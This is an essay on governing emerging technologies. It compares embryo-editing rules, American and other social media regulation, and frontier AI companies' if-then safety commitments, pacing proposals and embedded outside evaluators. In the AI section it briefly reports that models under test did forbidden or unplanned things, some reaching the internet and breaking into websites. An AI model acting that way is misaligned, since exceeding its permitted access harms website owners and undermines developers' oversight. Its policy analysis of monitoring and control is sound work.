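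Tie says hundreds of millions of people have diseases that editing might prevent. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thinks editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction", according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Greely's estimate looks closer for the near future, because most couples at risk can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a gene variant that causes disease, each embryo has an even chance of escaping it:

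chance that every embryo carries the variant = (1/2)ⁿ

If each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, the chance that all of them do is 12.5% with three embryos and 0.4% with eight. But embryos are hard to get and do not always lead to a birth. TecnoAndroid describes an American couple who wanted three or four children. After three rounds of treatment they had eight embryos with normal chromosomes, but only three were free of the variant. Editing could correct the variant in the other five. For the very few couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease, editing would be the only way to have an unaffected genetic child.

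The technology is much better than in 2018 but still not good enough. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes an experiment in which researchers used it on newly fertilised embryos and in some cases changed every copy of the target gene. They also found unintended changes elsewhere, embryos whose cells were not all genetically the same, and rare damage to chromosomes. An edited genome is permanent, unlike a drug that an adult can stop taking if it has side effects.

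In March 2019, several leading scientists called in *Nature* for countries to agree not to allow such pregnancies unless certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the director of the US National Institutes of Health backed the idea but other scientists did not. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations proposed a firmer pause in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*. They want stronger legal bans, no funding or academic credit for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the equipment and materials. These measures would add control points that the 2015 statement lacked.

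The organisations repeated the call in November 2025 in response to the companies' plans. Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing unproven safety, little medical need and unresolved ethical questions. The three bodies represent people who develop gene therapies for existing patients, and another scandal could damage that business. They may still be right about safety, but their interest may make them quicker to dismiss the couples whom embryo editing would help.

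A fixed ten years is also rather arbitrary. If nobody does the laboratory research, the safety question will be as open in 2035 as it is now. The proposal makes more sense if it stops pregnancies with edited embryos but lets embryo research continue under rules like Britain's, so that the evidence improves during the pause.

### A licence, a norm and patients who travel

In Britain, He Jiankui's experiment would have been a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. His team would have needed a licensed clinic, where staff knew that inspectors could examine the records and close the clinic. Forged papers might still have deceived an inspector, as they deceived people in Shenzhen, but colleagues with suspicions would have known whom to tell. The deterrent effect of these safeguards is hard to measure because so few people anywhere have tried to make a gene-edited baby.

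Licensing also provided a way to approve treatments, which the norm did not. The 2015 statement asked for broad agreement in society but gave nobody the job of deciding when it existed. Britain settled the matter for mitochondrial donation with a vote, and the HFEA could then approve patients individually. Later in 2015, Congress stopped the FDA from considering any trial that would put a genetically altered embryo in a woman. That prevents reckless experiments in the United States, but it also rules out a careful one like Newcastle's.

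British law does not apply to clinics abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation for a Jordanian couple. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. A clinic in Ukraine soon offered a similar treatment for infertility, a use Britain does not allow. R. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the American academies' 2017 committee, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will be next.

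The Warnock Committee expected countries to form their own views first and then work towards an international approach. More than forty years later there is still no binding global agreement, and a child edited abroad as an embryo could come home and eventually have children. National rules can reduce travel for treatment, since a woman accepted for treatment in Newcastle has little reason to go to Mexico. They do much less to deter patients who want something their own country forbids.

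## The internet and social media: regulation postponed

Britain set its limit on embryo research long before scientists could reach it, but from 1996 the United States let internet companies build first and planned to regulate only where problems appeared. The European Union, Britain and Australia passed their main laws on social media between 2022 and 2024, when billions of people were already using it.

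### Section 230

American law had long held publishers responsible for a libel they printed, even if a reader wrote it. In 1995 a New York court decided that Prodigy, an early online service, was a publisher because it removed some of its users' offensive messages. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have been safer from lawsuits. Congress wanted services to remove such material, so in February 1996 it passed Section 230, which is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code.

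Section 230 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post on them, and from liability for damages when they remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. Congress wrote in the statute that online services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and gave users a great deal of control over what they saw, and it expected that control to grow. It therefore left companies to decide what to remove and parents to choose filters. The protections do not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

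Congress tried to protect children in the same 1996 Act, which made it a crime to send them indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997 because it restricted adults' free speech. Under a narrower 1998 law, operators of commercial websites faced fines and up to six months in prison for making harmful material available to minors. They could defend themselves by showing that they checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card. Courts blocked this law too, so they were partly responsible for the postponement.

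Another 1998 law, which survived, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It is the main reason social networks later set 13 as their minimum age, though they generally accepted whatever date of birth a user typed in.

### The 1997 Framework

In December 1992 Al Gore, the incoming vice-president, said the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them to industry. Simon, writing in the *Wilson Quarterly*, describes how completely the administration had reversed itself by July 1997, when the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The Framework set out five principles:

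1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions.
3. Any law that proved necessary should be minimal, predictable and simple.
4. Governments should not assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting suited the internet.
5. The same principles should apply across borders.

The main reason was the pacing problem. The administration expected rules, especially those about a particular technology, to be out of date by the time governments finished them. It also wanted to prevent tariffs on online trade before "vested interests" formed to protect them. So it was already worried about entrenchment, but of bad rules rather than bad products. Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, called the Framework a commitment by government not to act, according to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). The Framework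 made permissionless innovation official policy seventeen years before Thierer's book.

The administration still expected governments to enforce contracts, protect copyright and prosecute fraud. It left privacy, content ratings and filters largely to industry. It promised to "reevaluate this policy" if industry failed to protect privacy, but it set no deadline and did not define failure. Twenty-five years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on online privacy.

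### Standards, domain names and encryption

The internet had technical rules from the start, though engineers wrote most of them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how researchers circulated proposals called Requests for Comment and agreed on common protocols for moving data between networks. The American government paid for much of the early work, then privatised the main academic network in 1995. Private bodies continued to set the standards, and one of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later refused a government request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.

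Domain names, the addresses people type into a browser, need a single master list, so whoever runs the list has some control over the internet. In 1998 the US government gave that job to a new non-profit organisation, ICANN, but supervised it under a contract until 2016.

Early technical choices can lock in mistakes too. The first protocols served a small group of users who trusted one another, so their designers built in little security. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that the worm gave policymakers a chance to fix the design, but they dealt only with individual incidents. By the early 2000s so many companies and users depended on the network that the flaws were effectively permanent.

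The US government did act early on encryption, with poor results. It classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted exports until around 2000. Vermeer finds that determined foreign users got it anyway, while American software firms lost sales. Some products included deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, which was still causing security problems decades later.

### What waiting gained

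The Framework predicted that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. American online retail sales alone passed $1 trillion in 2022. Section 230 let YouTube and Facebook carry material from billions of users without checking each item for libel, and it protected small forums and review sites in the same way. The Clinton administration later reported that its principles had proved durable, though it was judging its own policy.

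Postponing regulation probably contributed to this growth, though it is hard to say how much. It cannot explain American leadership on its own, because American companies also had a large home market, plenty of venture capital and leading research universities. The European Union gave online services a somewhat weaker shield from liability in 2000, and no European social network grew to a comparable size.

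### The evidence on adolescents' mental health

Some harms are fairly direct. The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government in which 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70% of those users had seen harmful content, and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour.

Researchers disagree much more about whether social media has made adolescents in general more anxious and depressed. Most of the evidence is correlational. For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026), Bilston, Brown and colleagues surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15. Those who had started using social media younger reported more symptoms, but age at first use explained only 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. Having an account explained 1–2%. A survey taken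 at one time also cannot show whether social media use caused the symptoms, since unhappy children may spend more time online.

Experiments are better at identifying causes. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by a similar amount.

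An effect of this size can still matter across a whole population. Suppose 10% of adolescents have symptoms bad enough to need treatment, and social media shifts everyone's score by 0.09 standard deviations. On a bell curve, where Φ is the share of people below a given point,

share needing treatment = 1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.09) ≈ 11.7%

That is about one-sixth more cases, although hardly anyone would notice the change in a typical teenager.

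*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) adds that the trials test the wrong thing. They usually measure the effects of quitting for a few weeks after years of use, whereas parents worry about children joining young and staying for years. Widespread use may also harm teenagers who abstain, because it changes how their friends socialise. The college study partly avoids this problem, since whole campuses got access together, and it still found a small effect. But its subjects were adults using an early version of Facebook. A large effect on younger teenagers remains possible, though nobody has clearly shown one.

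### Europe and Britain regulate late

By the time governments acted, it was hard for one family to opt out of social media. Before Australia's ban began, 85% of children said most people their age used it, and 43% said those without it were missing out. Nearly a quarter of parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These figures come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation of the ban by eSafety, the online safety regulator. They show that social media was entrenched in ordinary habits, apart from the influence of the companies' money and lawyers.

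| Law | Main duty | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to society, including to minors | 6% of worldwide turnover | August 2023 for the largest platforms |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and content harmful to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | March and July 2025 for these duties |
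| Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act | Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s having accounts | A$49.5 million at first, later A$109 million | December 2025 |

The European Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor public record of its advertisements and barriers to researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law by encouraging compulsive use. The law's effect on users is hard to measure because the law took effect in every member state at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

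In Britain, early fines under the Online Safety Act went to services far smaller than Instagram or TikTok. The regulator, Ofcom, fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 and a pornography company £1 million that December. Downloads of VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped when stricter age checks began in July 2025. The jump is evidence that people evaded the checks, but it shows little about whether children became safer. In June 2026 the government announced plans for its own under-16 ban. A minister said it would require "highly effective age assurance", whereas Australia requires only reasonable steps, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*.

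### Australia's ban after a year

The Australian law puts the duty on ten platforms and does not punish children or parents. In its first weeks, the companies removed about 4.7 million accounts, according to the regulator eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). This figure makes the ban look more effective than it was, because one child can have several accounts. Between late 2025 and March–April 2026, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. Many children use social media without their own account, and overall use fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

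*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, who should differ little except in whether the law applies to them. It found no clear difference in social media use between the two groups. But the study had only 408 participants and was designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a fall of ten points.

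Weak enforcement explains much of this. Among children who kept an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, as we would expect if most of them were still online. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%, an early sign of an unintended side effect. More encouragingly, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%. If children join mainly because their friends have, this drop may eventually matter more than the accounts removed so far.

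Enforcement has become tougher. In March 2026 the regulator began investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube after finding that children could repeat age checks until they passed. Parliament later doubled the maximum fine. Head Topics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year* reports that Meta had removed 1.5 million accounts by December, half of them since July. The investigations were still open, and Reddit was challenging the law in Australia's highest court.

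### The American trials over addictive design

Section 230 blocks most American lawsuits over what users post, so lawyers for young people sued over features social media companies had designed themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict.

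The companies settled most of the test cases that followed. In August Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers and to pay up to $18 billion in total to nearly all states and territories (Novak Jones 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). About $5 billion of this depends on the states reaching similar deals with Meta's rivals. Meta will pay over ten years (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*), so the yearly cost averages less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. About 9,800 injury claims against the four largest companies are still pending.

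A jury decides whether a product harmed one person, so these verdicts do not resolve the dispute about adolescents in general. Trials can still produce evidence by requiring executives to testify and making internal documents public, but settlements end this process early. Meta settled with the states a day after the head of Instagram testified and before Mark Zuckerberg took the stand, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

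Gans argues for making firms pay for the harm they cause rather than restricting them early. His argument depends on firms expecting to pay while they are still designing the product. But social media companies had good reason to think Section 230 protected them from liability, and the first verdict came about two decades after Facebook launched.

### Whether earlier rules would have helped

In 1997 there were no personalised feeds or modern smartphones. Facebook launched in 2004 and added its news feed in 2006, and the first iPhone went on sale in 2007. The laws Congress passed for children in the 1990s dealt mostly with pornography and data collection, and would have done nothing about infinite scroll. Congress also expected users to gain more control over what they saw, but recommendation algorithms gave much of that control to companies. Detailed rules written in 1997 would probably have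 addressed the concerns of the time and missed the later problems, like a law against road dust in 1908. Vermeer, who sees the early internet as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, declines to say whether stricter control would have been better or worse.

The stronger criticism is that the United States made almost no provision for revising its early decisions. Section 230 had no expiry date, whereas Britain's 1903 motoring law would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. Some rules would also have been useful however the internet developed. A general privacy law would have limited the data available for personalising feeds, and a right for researchers to study platforms could have produced better evidence, years earlier, on how they affected adolescents. Both would have imposed costs, particularly on small companies.

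Late rules can also fail to solve the problem they were written for. Australia's law covers accounts, so children can still watch a lot without one, and at 16 they get the same feeds as before. Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd, whose argument Khaama Press summarises, would rather regulate addictive design and data collection. They warn that stricter age checks would make more people hand over identity documents and could push children towards less moderated sites. Australia has planned for the possibility that it chose badly by requiring the government to begin an independent review within two years of the ban's start. The regulator is following more than 4,000 children and parents to inform that review.

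## AI companies: commitments that tie safeguards to capabilities

The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) started writing rules for themselves in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Most of these rules are if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to put a stated safeguard in place, or stop, if its model reaches a stated capability. No law required the first of these promises, and nobody outside the companies could enforce them.

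### How an if-then commitment works

A complete commitment has four parts. The company names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and lists the safeguards that a model with that capability needs. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes how Anthropic tied safeguards to its models' capabilities in the case of biological weapons. The company sorted its models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels of American biology laboratories. A level 2 model could give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could give substantial help to someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic's policy required level 3 models to have filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft. If these were not ready,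 the company had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make such weapons. He ordered further tests, even though rivals were preparing their own releases and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late at level 2.

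The next major model, Claude Opus 4, did trigger the safeguards. Anthropic released it in May 2025 under level 3 protections because the company's tests could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. Two months later OpenAI applied the equivalent safeguards in its own framework to ChatGPT Agent, also without firm proof that they were necessary. Both companies acted despite the uncertainty, as a cautious rule should require. But both had already prepared the safeguards, so neither had to choose between breaking its promise and accepting a long halt.

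These commitments resemble the graded controls that NIH wrote for recombinant DNA. One large difference is that NIH could withhold a laboratory's money, while Anthropic in 2025 wrote its own test, ran it and decided what the result meant, even though it stood to lose from a bad result. Figueroa and colleagues found this problem in their model, where firms do better by not looking for harm. Anthropic did look, and its conclusion about Claude 3.7 may well have been right, but outsiders had to trust the company's account.

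### Karnofsky's case for unfinished rules

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended such commitments in December 2024 in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He notes that nuclear regulators estimate the chance of a few specific events that would damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators measure a drug's effects on a list of health indicators chosen in advance. The dangers of AI are broader and vaguer. For biological weapons alone, a company would want to know which steps a model could help with, for which weapons and which attackers, and what would stop an attacker from stealing the model and retraining it.

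It may be impossible to get good answers until a model clearly poses the danger, and by then the risk may be serious. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades, as it has in other fields. This weakens the case for both of the pessimists' remedies, since halting AI until the science is ready could mean a very long halt, and leaving AI unregulated until then could mean decades of high risk.

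Karnofsky proposes that companies develop their safety practices the way they develop products: release an early version, find its faults and keep improving it. Google DeepMind took this approach in 2024 when it called its first framework "exploratory". Karnofsky accepts that such documents will be vague and poorly justified. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise them, and whether companies list the open questions and eventually answer them.

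This is a good argument for starting early, and Collingridge would probably have agreed with it. The comparison with software is weaker, because a company soon hears from customers about a bad product, but if it sets a threshold for biological weapons too high, it may not find out until somebody uses a model in an attack. A company can also weaken its own policy as easily as it can improve it, whereas NIH could relax a rule only through a public procedure. The number of revisions does not show whether they made the rules stricter or looser.

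### Revision or retreat

Anthropic published its first framework tying safeguards to capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so the next spring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish their own frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model if they could not keep its most severe risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later, and by the spring of 2025 about a dozen companies had published a framework.

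In February 2026 Anthropic, which had started the practice of tying safeguards to capabilities, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It kept its safety tests and promised regular public reports on risk.

One can read this as the kind of revision Karnofsky had recommended. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. Its older policy had already allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without comparable protection. Anthropic also continued to hold models back voluntarily. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it kept a model called Mythos from general release for four months. The wait began in February, the month the policy changed, and Amodei later said it had probably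 used up much of a lead of several months.

The other reading is that Anthropic retreated. The halt was the hardest part of the promise to keep, and the company removed it while its models were becoming more dangerous. NIH loosened its DNA rules because it had evidence that the hazard was smaller than scientists had feared, whereas Anthropic removed the halt because it had learned that its competitors would not stop. But competition was already expected in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a company that promises to pause only when no competitor is ahead or close behind would seldom have to pause.

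The change to the commitment seems better described as a retreat, even if the decision was sensible. Holding back Mythos shows that Anthropic was still willing to make sacrifices for safety. It does not replace the promise, because the purpose of committing in advance is to decide what to do before money is at stake.

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter that went beyond safeguards to support pacing the frontier, or slowing gains in capability. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA* reports that since that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models got onto the internet and broke into websites, so far without serious consequences.

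Amodei also called for pacing AI development on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), although in January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the incidents worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that misbehaved in the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

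He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, waiting leaves earlier development unprotected. Whether Amodei judged the moment well depends on how close the dangerous models are, which nobody knows.

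His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI said Amodei was right, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators was also the least demanding of the three steps, since it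 does not require anyone to slow down.

### How much time the measures buy

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

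Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put these measures into the group's model of AI development in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimated that the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The waiting period postpones them for longer, provided that the company applies it to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

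| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock and the others from Lifland. A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies again to each generation of models. If all research stopped during each wait and six generations remained, which is the number Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument, the total would be

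14 days × 6 generations = 84 days

During each wait, however, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the wait delays them by less than its full length.

All of these figures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Even a law imposing the 60-day wait on every company would provide only about a third of a year. The estimates are uncertain, and because both come from one model, their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. But the model would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten for Anthropic's voluntary wait to provide a year.

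Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. He may be right about the effect on Anthropic, since six weeks is half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. But how far a delay sets one company back is a poor measure of how much time it gives everyone else, because the other companies keep working.

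The benefits may also go beyond days of delay. Anthropic used the time mainly to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company moved dozens of people from building models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. A thief who copied an advanced model could undo years of caution, so if the work prevents one such theft, it will have been worth far more than three days of delay.

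Lifland wants much more than this. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. He would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models at a capability threshold, because he thinks risk assessment is so immature that any decision to block a model will be a disputed judgement call. This objection applies to if-then commitments generally. Computing power is much easier to measure than capability, though it indicates danger less directly.

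### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. This is an if-then commitment that the whole industry would share. No company would have to stop alone, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its own commitment.

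Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of AI that does what people intend, if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. They therefore want the first limit to depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. OpenAI has found this monitoring harder as models improve.

To measure progress they suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. As a model reads, it gives each possible next word a probability. If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

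perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that tends to improve steadily, whereas a company can argue for weeks over whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. But the score depends on the text used to calculate it, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own internal code for its published scores, so outsiders cannot check them. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist who proposed the measure, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies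 and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while making its models much more capable by training them to reason better.

The bigger gaps concern enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI did offer some evidence of good faith, saying that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, "at a real competitive cost". It paused without knowing whether its rivals would be equally careful, and gave this as a reason for wanting common standards.

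### What embedded evaluators could check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to resume, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, it released new models in September and November, before its shares began trading on 19 November.

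The same article contains some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company had already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed in October, that it had delayed pretraining a model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. The delay does not seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

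Amodei's main answer to the problem of trust is to embed outside evaluators in the company. In September he admitted that Anthropic's reports on risk run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In October Anthropic gave laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* explains that the company may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

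People with this access could answer most of the questions in Tech Trenches. They could compare pretraining plans with records of when pretraining began, and check which models researchers used during the 14 days and for what. They could also repeat the tests behind a decision like the one on Claude 3.7, or find out whether a report had left out something embarrassing. METR has already published one finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. It estimated from internal data and interviews that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

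The arrangement corrects a weakness in how the FAA oversaw Boeing. Boeing's own employees checked the 737 MAX, and their concerns did not reach the regulator. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic and can speak publicly. Like the NTSB, though, they can only report what they find and cannot make Anthropic stop.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praises the commitment but thinks companies have given evaluators less than they promised because they want to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the rules without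 revealing much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy.

### The dispute over Anthropic's strategy

Evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but some critics object to its basic plan. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, then revised the figure to 85 after reading the sequel. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car. Alberto reports that other sceptics dismissed the September essay as marketing ahead of the company's initial public offering.

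Amodei defends the strategy as a "race to the top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that leading the field also speeds it up, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach. He also wants binding law, and does not ask people to rely on companies' goodwill.

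Some evidence supports his view. OpenAI and Anthropic promised on the same day to admit evaluators, and if-then commitments spread from one company to most of the industry in under two years. But weaker practices can spread the same way, because rivals have less reason to keep their pledges to pause once the company that invented the pledge has given it up.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example pulls other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in his essay that a company can raise standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully, which strengthens the objection. Anthropic therefore needs to show that the extra influence it gains by leading is worth the speed it adds. OpenAI's promise is a sign of that influence, and METR's finding that Anthropic is moving twice as fast is a sign of the speed, but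 nobody has found a way to weigh one against the other.

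## Governments and frontier AI

A company's promises bind only that company, and it can withdraw them. In June 2026, three months before he called for a slower pace, Amodei asked for laws that would bind every frontier developer and explained why he had not asked sooner.

### Amodei's case for regulating in stages

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the wait partly by the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or do great harm on its own. But nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law might well have missed the worst risks. He thinks a fixed list of requirements written that early could easily have directed 95% of a company's compliance work to things that hardly matter. A company can rewrite its own list, but a legislature may need years to change a law.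 He therefore wanted the first laws to require only disclosure, with narrower and stricter laws to follow once there was more evidence.

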